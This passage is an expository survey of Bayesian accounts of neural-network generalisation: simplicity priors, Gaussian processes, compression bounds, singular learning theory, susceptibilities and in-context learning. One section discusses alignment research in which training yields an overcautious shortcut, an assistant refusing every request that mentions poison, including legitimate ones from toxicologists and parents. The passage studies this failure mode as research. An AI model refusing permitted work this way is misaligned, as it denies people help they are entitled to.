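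Changing σ_w also changes the weights from which training starts, so these results alone don't prove that the prior made the difference. Stronger evidence comes from a calculation of the posterior. The likelihood is 1 if a function gets every training output right and 0 if it doesn't, so the posterior is the prior restricted to functions that fit. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, that is 1 in 27 for a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs, and about 1 in 100 million for one that is wrong on 25%. Grouping functions by complexity then gives

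$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K) \times \big\langle (1-\varepsilon)^m \big\rangle$$

where S is the training set and the average is over the five functions of complexity K that are closest to the target. P(K) comes from the random draws and depends only on the network. The other factor depends only on the data.

Mingard and colleagues compared this prediction with the functions learned in 1,000 training runs. The predicted and actual distributions of complexity were very similar for both values of σ_w, across three targets and several training set sizes. Averaging over one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference. This is good evidence that the prior explains the result in this small system, but it doesn't show how closely gradient descent follows the posterior in larger networks.

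However, the calculation can't forecast what a network will learn from data whose rule is unknown, because finding ε requires the right output for every input, including those outside the training set. It can explain how a network learns a rule only if the researchers already know that rule. It also predicts only the complexity of the learned function, and by the 2^K count, about a billion functions have complexity 30.

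On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, increasing σ_w or the number of layers made trained networks less accurate. On MNIST, where they also sampled random networks, a larger σ_w made those networks' functions more complex. These results fit the theory, but the systems were too large to calculate the likelihood, so they had no predicted posterior to compare with the trained networks.

### Very wide networks

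Random sampling is hopeless for a network that classifies photographs, but there is a formula for the prior if the network is wide enough. Radford Neal found this in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer, and other researchers later extended it to deep ones. Write the output as

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\, h_i(x)$$

where h_i(x) is the output of hidden unit i and v_i is its random weight, with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a sum of many small independent terms. By the central limit theorem, its distribution approaches a Gaussian as N grows. The outputs for any set of inputs are also jointly Gaussian, and a distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process. Its covariance function, or kernel, is

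$$k(x, x') = \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,h(x')\big]$$

The kernel measures how similar the network's outputs for two inputs tend to be before training. It depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

Once the kernel is known, exact Bayesian inference requires only matrix algebra. Suppose every output has a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and the kernel for inputs x and x′ is 0.8. If the output for x is observed to be exactly 2, the posterior for the output at x′ has mean 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and standard deviation √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. If the kernel were 0, this observation would leave the prior for x′ unchanged.

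The formula also works quite well for networks of ordinary width. Valle Pérez and colleagues labelled ten MNIST digits with ten million random networks, each with two hidden layers of 784 units. The frequency of each set of labels closely matched its probability under the Gaussian process.

In the infinite limit, however, the network loses the ability to learn features. In an ordinary network, training changes the hidden layers, so pictures of a white cat and a white dog that at first produced similar hidden outputs can end up with very different ones. This is how a network could learn that colour doesn't matter for telling cats from dogs. In an infinitely wide network, each unit contributes so little that the network can fit the labels while the correlations between its hidden outputs stay fixed. The 0.8 in the example above would stay the same whatever the labels were. If the architecture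 makes the white cat resemble the white dog, training on other animals will not change that.

Mingard and colleagues point out that changes in these correlations allow a network to reuse on one task what it learned on another. They do not think the loss affects their main argument, because infinitely wide networks also generalise well despite being able to memorise, so feature learning can't be the basic reason networks generalise. That is reasonable for small image collections, but they suspect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases other than simplicity, which their method doesn't measure.

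The loss comes from the infinite limit, not from Bayes' rule. In the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the 2025 paper, one referee mentioned Bayesian theories from 2023, by Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel and by Pacelli and colleagues, that go beyond infinite width to study feature learning. The referee also asked what the simplicity argument adds to existing work on wide networks, which can already calculate the error when the kernel suits the task. Mingard's team replied in the published paper that such calculations show how the kernel must match the data but don't explain why it so often does.

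### A guarantee from file size

A prior over functions can also provide a guarantee without anyone having to believe in it. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses such guarantees to argue that large networks do not need a new theory of generalisation. His starting point is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x:

$$\text{penalty} = \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

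If γ = 2, the penalty on the coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on a constant term of the same size. In Wilson's demonstration, a polynomial of order 150 fits a simple curve to simple data but can still pass through every point of pure noise. Neural networks behave similarly. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, because it makes some solutions less likely without ruling any out.

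Wilson also gives an example of how a careless prior can mislead. A standard textbook reports that Bayesian model comparison favours polynomials of intermediate order. He attributes this to the textbook's prior, which treats all the coefficients alike. With a prior that shrinks the higher-order terms, the comparison could have favoured a polynomial of any order, however high.

His formal argument extends the guarantee for held-out tests to the training data. For one hypothesis h fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true error rate R(h) exceeds the observed rate R̂(h) by ε or more with probability of at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of independent examples. But training chooses h to fit those same examples, so the guarantee has to cover every hypothesis at once. We can do this by dividing the total allowed chance of failure, δ, among the hypotheses in proportion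 to a prior P(h). Setting e^(−2nε²) = δP(h) and solving for ε gives the countable-hypothesis bound. With probability of at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The bound requires a countable set of hypotheses and a prior chosen without looking at the data. It still holds if the prior is wrong or the training method doesn't use it, though a bad prior makes the bound looser.

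Wilson chooses a prior that gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. If the trained network compresses to a file of C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. Suppose a network makes no errors on 50,000 training images and compresses to 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. Then ln(1/P(h)) is at most 6,950. For δ = 0.05, the other term in the numerator is 3.0, so

$$R(h) \le 0 + \sqrt{\frac{6950 + 3.0}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.264$$

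The true error rate is therefore at most 26.4%, with 95% confidence. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a huge network can still have a useful bound.

However, the compressed file has to be tiny. With 50,000 images, the bound exceeds 100% once the file is larger than about 18 kilobytes, whereas a network with 11 million weights normally takes about 44 megabytes. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related bound with the prior from a Gaussian process. For a network that sorted images into two groups, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST, where the true error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where the true error was 32.0%. Guessing gives an error of 50%, so the CIFAR-10 bound guarantees almost nothing, although the bounds did rise and fall with the true errors.

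An engineer who wants to know a network's error rate would get a much better estimate from the 10,000 held-out images, which gave a margin of 1.4 points, than from the bound. The bound is useful because it explains how a network with far more weights than examples can generalise at all. It does not explain why training finds solutions that compress so well. Wilson suggests that in larger networks, solutions that tolerate changes to their weights fill a greater share of weight space, an idea related to the local learning coefficient, but he considers the full explanation an open question.

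The bound, like the guarantee from a held-out test, covers only the distribution that produced the training data. Suppose Hanada's two cat classifiers both compress to 10,000 bits and fit 50,000 training pictures perfectly. The bound then guarantees that each has an error rate of at most 26.4% on pictures from the same source, whether it calls a white cat a cat or a dog.

### What counts as simple

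One referee in the *Peer Review File* objected that the seven-input network was "extremely unrealistic" and thought the paper's title should be limited to that network. The researchers compared it to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet from which physicists have learned a great deal about real magnets. They also added a network with 128 yes-or-no inputs, which behaved similarly. A simplified model is a fair way to study why networks generalise at all, but the prior of a network in practical use remains unmeasured. Even for seven inputs, 100 million draws cannot directly estimate the frequency of any function much rarer than one in 100 million, and nearly all the 3.4 × 10³⁸ functions must be far rarer than that.

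Defining "simple" is a more basic problem. The Lempel–Ziv score depends on the order in which researchers list the inputs, and a scrambled order can make the same function look complex. Mingard and colleagues argue that their natural order is a fair choice because a scrambled one would take many bits to describe. They report that several measures of complexity agree fairly well for yes-or-no functions, but they know of no such comparison for popular image datasets.

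Some functions have short descriptions but are rare in the network's prior. With five inputs, the string "1001" repeated eight times describes the function that outputs 1 when the last two inputs are equal. The string has a low Lempel–Ziv score, yet the function never appeared in 100 million random draws. Networks also learned it less well than "0011" repeated eight times, which just copies one of the inputs. Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, also has a very short program, but a trained network can do worse than guessing on it. Changing any single input reverses the answer, so a learner biased toward giving similar inputs similar outputs will go wrong. These cases are consistent with the bound, which limits only how common complex functions can be. But they show that a short description in words or code doesn't guarantee that a network will learn a function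 easily.

For images, the researchers had to use another measure, the share of images whose labels can change when the pixels change slightly. This measures how smooth a function is. A function can be smooth without having a short program, and vice versa, so evidence that image networks favour smooth functions is only indirect evidence that they favour short programs.

### Two rules of equal simplicity

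Even if everyone agreed on how to measure simplicity, it would not always be an advantage. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a difficult problem probably has no trivial solution, so a simple rule that seems to solve it is likely to be a shortcut that will fail in deployment. It proposes a prior against overly simple solutions and uses a deliberately weak network to detect shortcuts in the data. Such a prior makes sense for the skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink, but not for data that really do follow a simple rule. The training data alone may not show which case applies.

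A preference for simplicity also gives no reason to choose between two equally simple rules. "Go by shape" and "go by colour" are equally short, so the white cat could get either label. However, the parameter-function map assigns a probability to each rule, so it can sometimes favour one of them.

Suppose a classifier multiplies four inputs by their weights, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive. One input is +1 for a cat's shape and −1 for a dog's. The other three are all +1 for a dark animal and −1 for a white one. In the training data, every cat is dark and every dog is white. Let A be the weight on shape and B the sum of the three weights on colour. The classifier fits all the training data if A + B > 0. It classifies a white cat correctly if A − B > 0.

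If each weight is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, A has variance 1 and B has variance 3. The correlation between A + B and A − B is then (1 − 3)/4 = −1/2, so the probability that both are positive is 1/6. Half of all weight settings fit the training data. Of these, one third classify the white cat as a cat and two thirds classify it as a dog. The split would be even if colour had only one input.

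The forecast depends on how many inputs carry each property, not on how simple the two rules are. It can be calculated before training and compared with weights drawn at random from those that fit. For a real image classifier, random draws would almost never fit the training set, so the share of fitting weights that follow each rule can't be measured directly. A Gaussian process can estimate these shares for a very wide network, but its kernel fixes in advance how similar a white cat is to a white dog, and learning features could change that similarity.

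## Singular learning theory and which solutions a posterior prefers

Sampling weights at random shows how much of weight space each rule occupies, but only for tiny networks. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead uses the shape of the loss around each solution. If researchers can find one setting of the weights for each of two rules, they can use the theory to estimate which rule the posterior favours and how that changes with the amount of data.

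### Many weight settings, one function

Much of classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings give different predictions, and that a small change in any direction makes some difference. Statisticians call such a model regular. Given enough data, its posterior is a narrow Gaussian around the best setting. The Laplace approximation relies on this, and so does the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing models. For a model with d parameters and an average loss of ℓ on n examples, the score is

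$$\text{BIC} = n\ell + \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

where lower is better and the logarithm is natural.

Neural networks are singular, not regular. For example, a small network with two inputs, one hidden unit and three weights might output c(ax₁ + bx₂). Doubling c while halving a and b leaves the output unchanged. If the correct output is always 0, setting c = 0 produces it for any a and b. The loss is therefore completely flat in some directions, where the Gaussian approximation behind BIC would need infinite width, so the derivation of BIC fails.

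The resulting error can be very large. For a network with a million weights and 50,000 training images in ten classes, the second term of BIC is about 5.4 million. Guessing the class at random needs no weights and has a total loss of 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000. BIC therefore ranks guessing above the network, even if the network is always right. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that BIC would almost never select a deep network. In 2013 Watanabe proved a formula that also covers singular models, which replaces d/2 with a number λ that can be much smaller.

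This λ is the local learning coefficient. To define it, take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, accordingly describe λ as the number of bits it takes to specify weights that are half as far from the best loss. A solution with a low λ leaves many ways to change the weights without doing much harm.

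In a regular model, λ is always d/2, which would be 1.5 for three weights. In the small network above, λ depends on the function. The network outputs 2x₁ + x₂ when its weights satisfy two conditions, ca = 2 and cb = 1, and λ is 1. It outputs 0 whenever c = 0, which is a single condition, and λ is 1/2. When the conditions are this simple, λ is half their number, so Murfet and colleagues treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters, though it need not be a whole number.

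λ also determines how well a Bayesian network predicts. If some setting of the weights is exactly right, the posterior predictive's average error on new data, measured as extra log loss, approaches λ/n. A network with millions of weights can therefore predict as well as a regular model with far fewer. Keeping only the single most probable setting gives an error of C/n, where C is generally larger than λ. In a regular model the two are equal, so averaging has no such advantage there. If the model is misspecified, these results need further conditions.

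### Accuracy against simplicity

For any region U of weight space, define

$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ_n(w) is the average loss on them (the negative log-likelihood per example), and φ is the prior. The integrand is the likelihood times the prior, so Z_n(U) divided by the same integral over all weights is the posterior probability of U.

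Most of the integral comes from weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest in the region, since e^(−nℓ) falls off quickly beyond that. By the definition of λ, the volume of those weights is proportional to n^(−λ). Z is therefore roughly e^(−nℓ) × n^(−λ), and

$$-\log Z_n(U) \approx n\ell + \lambda \log n$$

where ℓ is now the loss of the best setting in U. The region with the smaller total has the higher posterior probability.

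Now suppose that two regions compete. U contains a simpler solution, and V contains a more accurate one. V's loss is lower by 0.01 per example, but its λ is higher by 40. The log-odds in favour of U are then

$$\log\frac{p(U)}{p(V)} \approx 40\log n - 0.01\,n$$

| Examples (n) | Advantage of U in simplicity | Advantage of V in accuracy | Log-odds for U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 368 | 100 | +268 |
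| 42,600 | 426 | 426 | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 461 | 1,000 | −539 |

Log-odds of 268 correspond to odds of about 10¹¹⁶ to one, so at 10,000 examples practically the whole posterior is on U. If the formula were exact, the posterior would go from 99% on U to 99% on V within about 1,000 examples around the crossover.

An advantage of 0.01 per example could mean that the two solutions agree on 99 examples out of 100, and that on the other one V gives the right answer about 2.7 times as much probability as the other solution does. At the crossover, the training set contains about 426 of these informative examples. If two examples in every 100 were informative, the crossover would come at about 19,800 training examples.

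If none are informative, the log-odds are 40 log n, so the simpler solution is ahead at any sample size and its lead grows with more data of the same kind. Hanada's two cat classifiers are in this situation, since they fit the training pictures equally well. If they occupy separate regions of weight space, the one with the lower λ should dominate the posterior. We can estimate λ without a picture of a white cat.

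### A simple solution that nobody intended

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Most alignment methods shape the data a model trains on. A developer might want an assistant to refuse dangerous requests but to help toxicologists, crime novelists and worried parents who ask about poisons. V is the intended rule with all its exceptions, and U is the rule of refusing any request that mentions poison. The training data include the exceptions, so V has the lower loss, but with too few examples the posterior can still favour U.

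This differs from underspecification, where the data don't determine which solution is intended, because here the posterior would concentrate on the intended solution given enough data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that even a perfect specification may not be sufficient, because training on a finite dataset can still produce a simplified version of what the developer intended.

The argument assumes that the intended behaviour has a higher λ than the shortcut. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues defend this informally, on the grounds that human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions. This is plausible, but λ depends on the network, and a rule that takes pages to write down might add little to λ for a model already trained on millions of pages about people. The argument also assumes that n is below the crossover, where n/log n equals the difference in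 λ divided by the difference in loss. Checking this for a real assistant requires knowing both differences. Finally, the argument assumes that the terms missing from the approximation cancel, that SGD tends to find what the posterior favours, and that further training has the same effect as more examples.

The same preference for simplicity can also help generalisation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and others on small transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a simpler solution, with a lower estimated λ, that worked on new problems. They then moved to one that had memorised the training problems. The formula covers both cases, but it can't identify the intended solution.

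### Estimating λ around a trained network

For a real network, researchers can neither derive λ on paper nor explore the whole posterior. They start from the trained weights w* and sample only nearby, from

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

where L_n is the average training loss. The second term works like weight decay, except that it pulls the weights towards w* instead of towards zero. The factor β, typically 1/log n, reduces the influence of the data, which makes this a tempered posterior. The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with random noise added to every step. The estimate is then

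$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss of the samples} - \text{loss at } w^*\big)$$

With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the sampled weights have an average loss 0.05 above the trained network's, the estimate is 54. The same noise would raise the loss less around a simpler solution.

It is uncertain how far to trust such estimates. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that existing proofs that these samplers converge assume the slope of the loss doesn't grow too fast, which is false even for linear networks with more than one layer. They therefore tested five samplers on linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, whose exact λ is known. Every sampler was right on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was accurate, a significant fraction of its runs broke down. A version that adjusts the step for each weight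 was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions correctly.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also sampled around parts of a small language model whose true λ is unknown. When the step size was too large, the adjusted version failed obviously, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number with no warning. It is therefore safer to use estimates of λ to compare solutions than to treat them as absolute values, and the sampler should be one whose failures are easy to see.

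### Choosing the rule by changing the data

The same samples can be used to estimate how a network would respond to different training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow a term from physics and call this response a susceptibility. Let φ(w) be some property of the network, such as its loss, and let h be the amount by which the training data shift towards a chosen kind of example. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ over the local posterior changes with h, divided by nβ. It equals a covariance:

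$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{\partial \langle\varphi\rangle}{\partial h} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\varphi(w),\, \Delta L(w)\big)$$

Here ΔL is the change in loss that the shift would cause at weights w, and φ is the property, not the prior. Researchers can calculate the covariance from samples around the existing network, without retraining it. When φ is the network's loss, the result indicates whether more examples of that kind would raise or lower λ.

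Baker and colleagues first used susceptibilities to describe a network's structure. Their language model had three million weights and 16 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. The pattern of susceptibilities distinguished the heads that continue repeated phrases, which earlier work had identified by other means. The same separation appeared in all four networks they trained. This was good evidence that susceptibilities reflect something real, but it did not predict any behaviour.

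Wang and Murfet did make a forecast, using the bracket task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which a nesting rule and a counting rule both fit the training data. The rules disagree about strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested, and the training data contain no such strings. A network scores close to 1 on a test made of these strings if it follows the nesting rule and close to 0 if it follows the counting rule.

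The experiment had four steps:

1. Wang and Murfet took 30 trained networks that ranged from one rule to the other, and measured how each training string affected λ in each network.
2. They looked for strings that affected the two rules very differently. Strings that were properly nested apart from an extra pair of closing brackets at the end raised λ for the nesting rule. Another group, with nearly equal counts, raised it for the counting rule.
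3. They generated more strings of each type and added them to the training data, making two new datasets. Both rules classify all the added strings identically.
4. They trained 100 new networks on each dataset and on the original one.

Making one rule more complex was predicted to push networks towards the other. On the original data, the average score on the excluded strings was 0.310. With the almost-nested strings added, it fell to 0.004, and all 100 networks learned to count. With the almost-equal strings, it rose to 0.497.

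Both shifts were in the predicted direction, but estimates of λ supported the explanation in only one case. Wang and Murfet estimated λ on the new datasets for 15 of the older networks. The almost-nested strings raised λ for the nesting rule and barely changed it for the counting rule, as intended. The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise λ for the counting rule, but they lowered it for both rules, and by much more for the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a method that assumes tiny changes.

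This is a prediction of behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, which few other Bayesian accounts of neural networks have produced. However, it gave only the direction of each shift, not its size. The researchers already knew both rules and had networks that followed each, which they could identify only by testing them on the excluded strings. For a large language model, nobody has a list of the candidate rules. A second experiment in the same paper needed less sorting of networks beforehand but concerned a known mechanism. Wang and Murfet could nearly prevent the phrase-continuing heads from forming, or make them form earlier, by changing how much repeated phrases counted in training.

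In November 2026 a different group, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, made another successful forecast in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They trained a network with 15 million weights to generate grids in which a connected path of filled squares runs from bottom to top. Susceptibilities at the squares that had to be filled led them to expect that the network would learn this requirement better from sparser grids. The retrained network learned faster from data weighted towards sparse grids and slower from data weighted towards dense ones. Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient predicted this as cleanly, though one comparison of gradients showed a similar pattern. The group forecast how fast the network would learn, not how it would behave on unfamiliar inputs.

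Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically study how the sampler's settings affect their results. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) raises the related concern that a susceptibility comes from sampling around fixed weights, with no independent continuations of training to show whether the response is reproducible. The bracket experiment partly addresses this concern because its conclusions rest on 100 retrained networks per dataset as well as on the sampler.

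### Errors at finite data

Watanabe's formula is exact only as n goes to infinity while the network stays the same size. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob (2025) accepts the theorem but doubts that it describes real networks, which have so many weights that the terms the formula leaves out can be huge. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to make those terms negligible grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

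This could change whether the posterior gives more weight to U or V. Suppose the region around U is 10% narrower than the one around V in each of 10,000 directions, which is a modest assumption for a network with millions of weights. This leaves both values of λ unchanged but multiplies Z(U) by 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which lowers the log-odds of U over V by about 1,054. At 10,000 examples, V would then be ahead by about 785, whereas U was ahead by 268 under the formula.

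Vaintrob also objects that λ depends on exact coincidences. In the three-weight network, suppose the correct output is 0.001x₁ instead of 0. Setting c = 0 is then not quite right, so λ for the correct function rises from 1/2 to 1. But if the outputs have noise with a standard deviation of 1, detecting the difference takes on the order of a million examples, and until then the posterior behaves as if λ were still 1/2. A single tiny effect like this is easy to handle, but in trained networks the components of a weight matrix tend to shrink gradually, with no clear gap between those that matter and those that don't, and each component becomes detectable at a different n. Vaintrob reports that when the theory treats the small components of such a matrix as zero, even its predicted growth rate for −log Z is wrong.

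The other example is a network that learns clock arithmetic, such as 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Mean-field theory, a rival approach from physics, treats each hidden unit as a random draw from a common distribution. Its predictions matched experiments, and the spread of the units, not the geometry around any single solution, contributed most to −log Z.

Vaintrob doesn't regard these arguments as conclusive. Approximations often work far outside the range where theory guarantees them, and in an earlier online discussion Vaintrob expected realistic datasets to be large enough. In the later essay, Vaintrob also praises the experiments, including those of Baker and colleagues, because estimates of λ and susceptibilities are useful measurements even where Watanabe's limit doesn't apply. The objection therefore weakens the argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, which depends on the formula,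 more than the bracket experiment, where retraining confirmed the forecast.

### What λ leaves out

Joar Skalse, one of the researchers who studied random weights as a prior, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain which functions networks learn. A learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over the weights and on its parameter-function map, and Watanabe's main theorems hold for almost any choice of either. The theorems imply that the posterior favours solutions with a low λ, but not that those solutions are simple in any ordinary sense.

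Adding the fixed term 2x₁ + x₂ to the three-weight network's output reverses the ranking. The network then computes 2x₁ + x₂ + c(ax₁ + bx₂), which can still produce exactly the same functions. But setting c = 0 now gives 2x₁ + x₂, so that function has a λ of 1/2, while an output of 0 requires both ca = −2 and cb = −1 and has a λ of 1. The network therefore favours the more complicated function. Skalse made the same point with a 15-parameter polynomial.

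Daniel Murfet replied in the comments that he wasn't sure the polynomial had the values of λ that Skalse claimed, but he agreed that such models exist. In his view, λ measures how hard it is to represent a function within a particular model, so there is no reason for it to match the length of the shortest program. He thought the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, but is still far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was the criticism. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* adds that Skalse's alternative, which starts from the parameter-function map, is itself a study of singular models and could count as part of the theory.

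Both sides expect low λ and simplicity to go together in real neural networks, but someone has to measure whether they do. In the white cat example, the theory can't derive the rules "go by shape" and "go by colour" from the architecture and the training pictures. Someone has to suggest the two rules, train a network that follows each, and estimate λ for both. If the network being studied has learned a third rule that nobody suggested, the comparison will miss it.

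## The view that trained models make Bayesian inferences from their input

Singular learning theory concerns the weights that training produces, but a trained model also adapts to its input without changing its weights. For example, a language model given three English sentences with their French translations will usually translate a fourth. Many researchers describe this in-context learning as Bayesian inference about which source produced the prompt. This claim is easier to test than claims about weights because researchers can invent the sources and calculate exactly what Bayes' rule implies.

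### Why predicting the next symbol leads to the posterior

Suppose a computer generates each training sequence by drawing a source θ from a prior p(θ) and then drawing symbols from that source. The network never receives θ. At each position it reads the symbols so far, c, and assigns a probability q(y | c) to every possible next symbol y. Its loss is −log q(y | c) for the symbol y that follows.

Take all the training sequences that begin with the same c, and let P(y | c) be the share that continue with y. The average loss after c is

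$$-\sum_y P(y \mid c)\log q(y \mid c) = -\sum_y P(y \mid c)\log P(y \mid c) + \sum_y P(y \mid c)\log\frac{P(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}$$

The network has no influence on the first sum on the right. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and q, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when q equals P. Since a sequence that begins with c came from source θ with probability p(θ | c),

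$$P(y \mid c) = \int p(y \mid c, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid c)\, d\theta$$

This is the posterior predictive. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) gives a short version of the proof and notes that it holds for any architecture. The proof identifies the best possible output, but doesn't show that a given network can produce it or that training will find it.

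For example, suppose half the sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 sequences from each, about 125 from the fair coin and 729 from the biased one begin with three heads. After three heads, the probability that the coin is the biased one is 729/854, or 0.854, and the probability of another head is 0.854 × 0.9 + 0.146 × 0.5 = 0.841. The network can learn to output 0.841 just by matching how often a fourth head followed the first three in training.

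Each head multiplies the odds on the biased coin by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each tail divides them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. After h heads and t tails,

$$\text{log-odds of the biased coin} = 0.588\,h - 1.609\,t$$

A network can therefore give the right forecast by counting heads and tails and converting the two counts into a probability, and only the conversion depends on the prior. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) suggest that transformers work in roughly this way, with attention selecting and counting the relevant earlier symbols and the layers that process each position separately turning the counts into a forecast.

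To test whether networks learn the prior, they trained one small transformer on flips of coins with a 20% or 80% chance of heads, and another on flips of coins whose chance of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. On new sequences from the 20% and 80% coins, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between exact Bayesian calculations with the two priors was 2.290 bits.

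### Twenty tails in a row

If the network trained on the fair coin and the 90% coin receives a prompt of 20 tails, the odds are about 10¹⁴ to one in favour of the fair coin, so Bayes' rule gives the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. Inference over this mixture can never put the chance of heads below 0.5, because neither coin favours tails. A person would suspect a coin other than these two. An analyst with a flat prior on the coin's bias would put the chance of heads at 1/22, the same figure as for the part that passed 20 tests.

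Training hardly affects the network's output after 20 tails, since only about one training sequence in 2.1 million begins that way. If the network output 1/22 instead of 0.5, its average loss at that position would rise by less than a millionth of a bit. Only about one sequence in two quadrillion begins with 50 tails, so that prompt will never have occurred in training. The network has learned to convert counts into forecasts only for the counts it was trained on. For other counts, it may still output 0.5, move towards the flat-prior answer or do something else.

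The Bayesian answer may not even be desirable. A research note, *Non-identifiable behaviour of meta-learned Bayesian inference*, considers a network trained on two sources, one producing a certain symbol with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. In the test sequence, the symbol appears half the time. As with Grünwald and van Ommen's fair coin, a slight chance excess or shortage of the symbol puts most of the posterior probability on one source, so the Bayesian forecast is close to 2/3 or 1/3. A network that gave the two sources equal weight would correctly forecast 1/2.

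### Small networks and exact answers

Agarwal and colleagues trained transformers with about 2.7 million weights on tasks with a known posterior. In one task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one pair at a time. Bayes' rule divides the probability equally among the outputs that have not yet appeared, so after 15 pairs each of the remaining five gets 20%. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, too many to memorise. The researchers compared the entropy of the network's forecasts, which measures how spread out they are, with the entropy given by Bayes' rule. On 2,000 new matchings, the average error was 0.003 bits. A plain network of the same size, with neither attention nor memory, had an error of 1.85 bits.

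Another task used hidden Markov models, sources that move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol from each. To predict the next symbol, the network has to update the probability of each of five states, accounting for both the latest symbol and the chance that the state has changed. The transformer's error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. An LSTM, an older architecture that reads one symbol at a time, had done as well as the transformer on the matchings but failed here, with an error of 0.41 bits.

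The researchers also trained a transformer without attention in its last two layers. Its error was 0.0016 bits at 20 symbols but 1.79 bits at 50. Both transformers followed Bayes' rule closely at familiar lengths, but only the other one continued to do so on longer sequences. This is another case of underspecification, and it was hard to detect from the error at 20 symbols.

Trained networks can also miss the posterior on familiar inputs. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) generated half their sequences from arbitrary matchings of the numbers 0 to 15 and half from rotations, which add the same amount to every number and wrap around after 15. After two pairs that fit the same rotation, the posterior probability that a rotation generated the sequence rises from 50% to 94%, and a third pair raises it to 99.5%. When the symbols were the numbers themselves,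 a network with 2.8 million weights had an error of 0.12 bits, and one with 152 million had an error of 0.005 bits.

The researchers then relabeled the numbers in every sequence and stated the new labels at the start. This doesn't change the Bayesian problem, but the small network's error rose to 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million weights did hardly better, at 1.17. Networks learned to decode the labels perfectly when that was the whole task, but one that had to decode the labels and also add the numbers reached only 18.6% accuracy. Labels that stayed the same across sequences caused no difficulty. The correct posterior minimized the expected log loss in every version, so the networks failed because training didn't find a way to compute it, which we couldn't have predicted from the derivation.

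### Looking for beliefs inside the network

If a network keeps a running posterior, researchers may be able to find it in the activations, the numbers that its layers pass on. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues looked for one using a source of symbols with three hidden states. Any set of probabilities for the three states corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule, and the points it can reach form a fractal.

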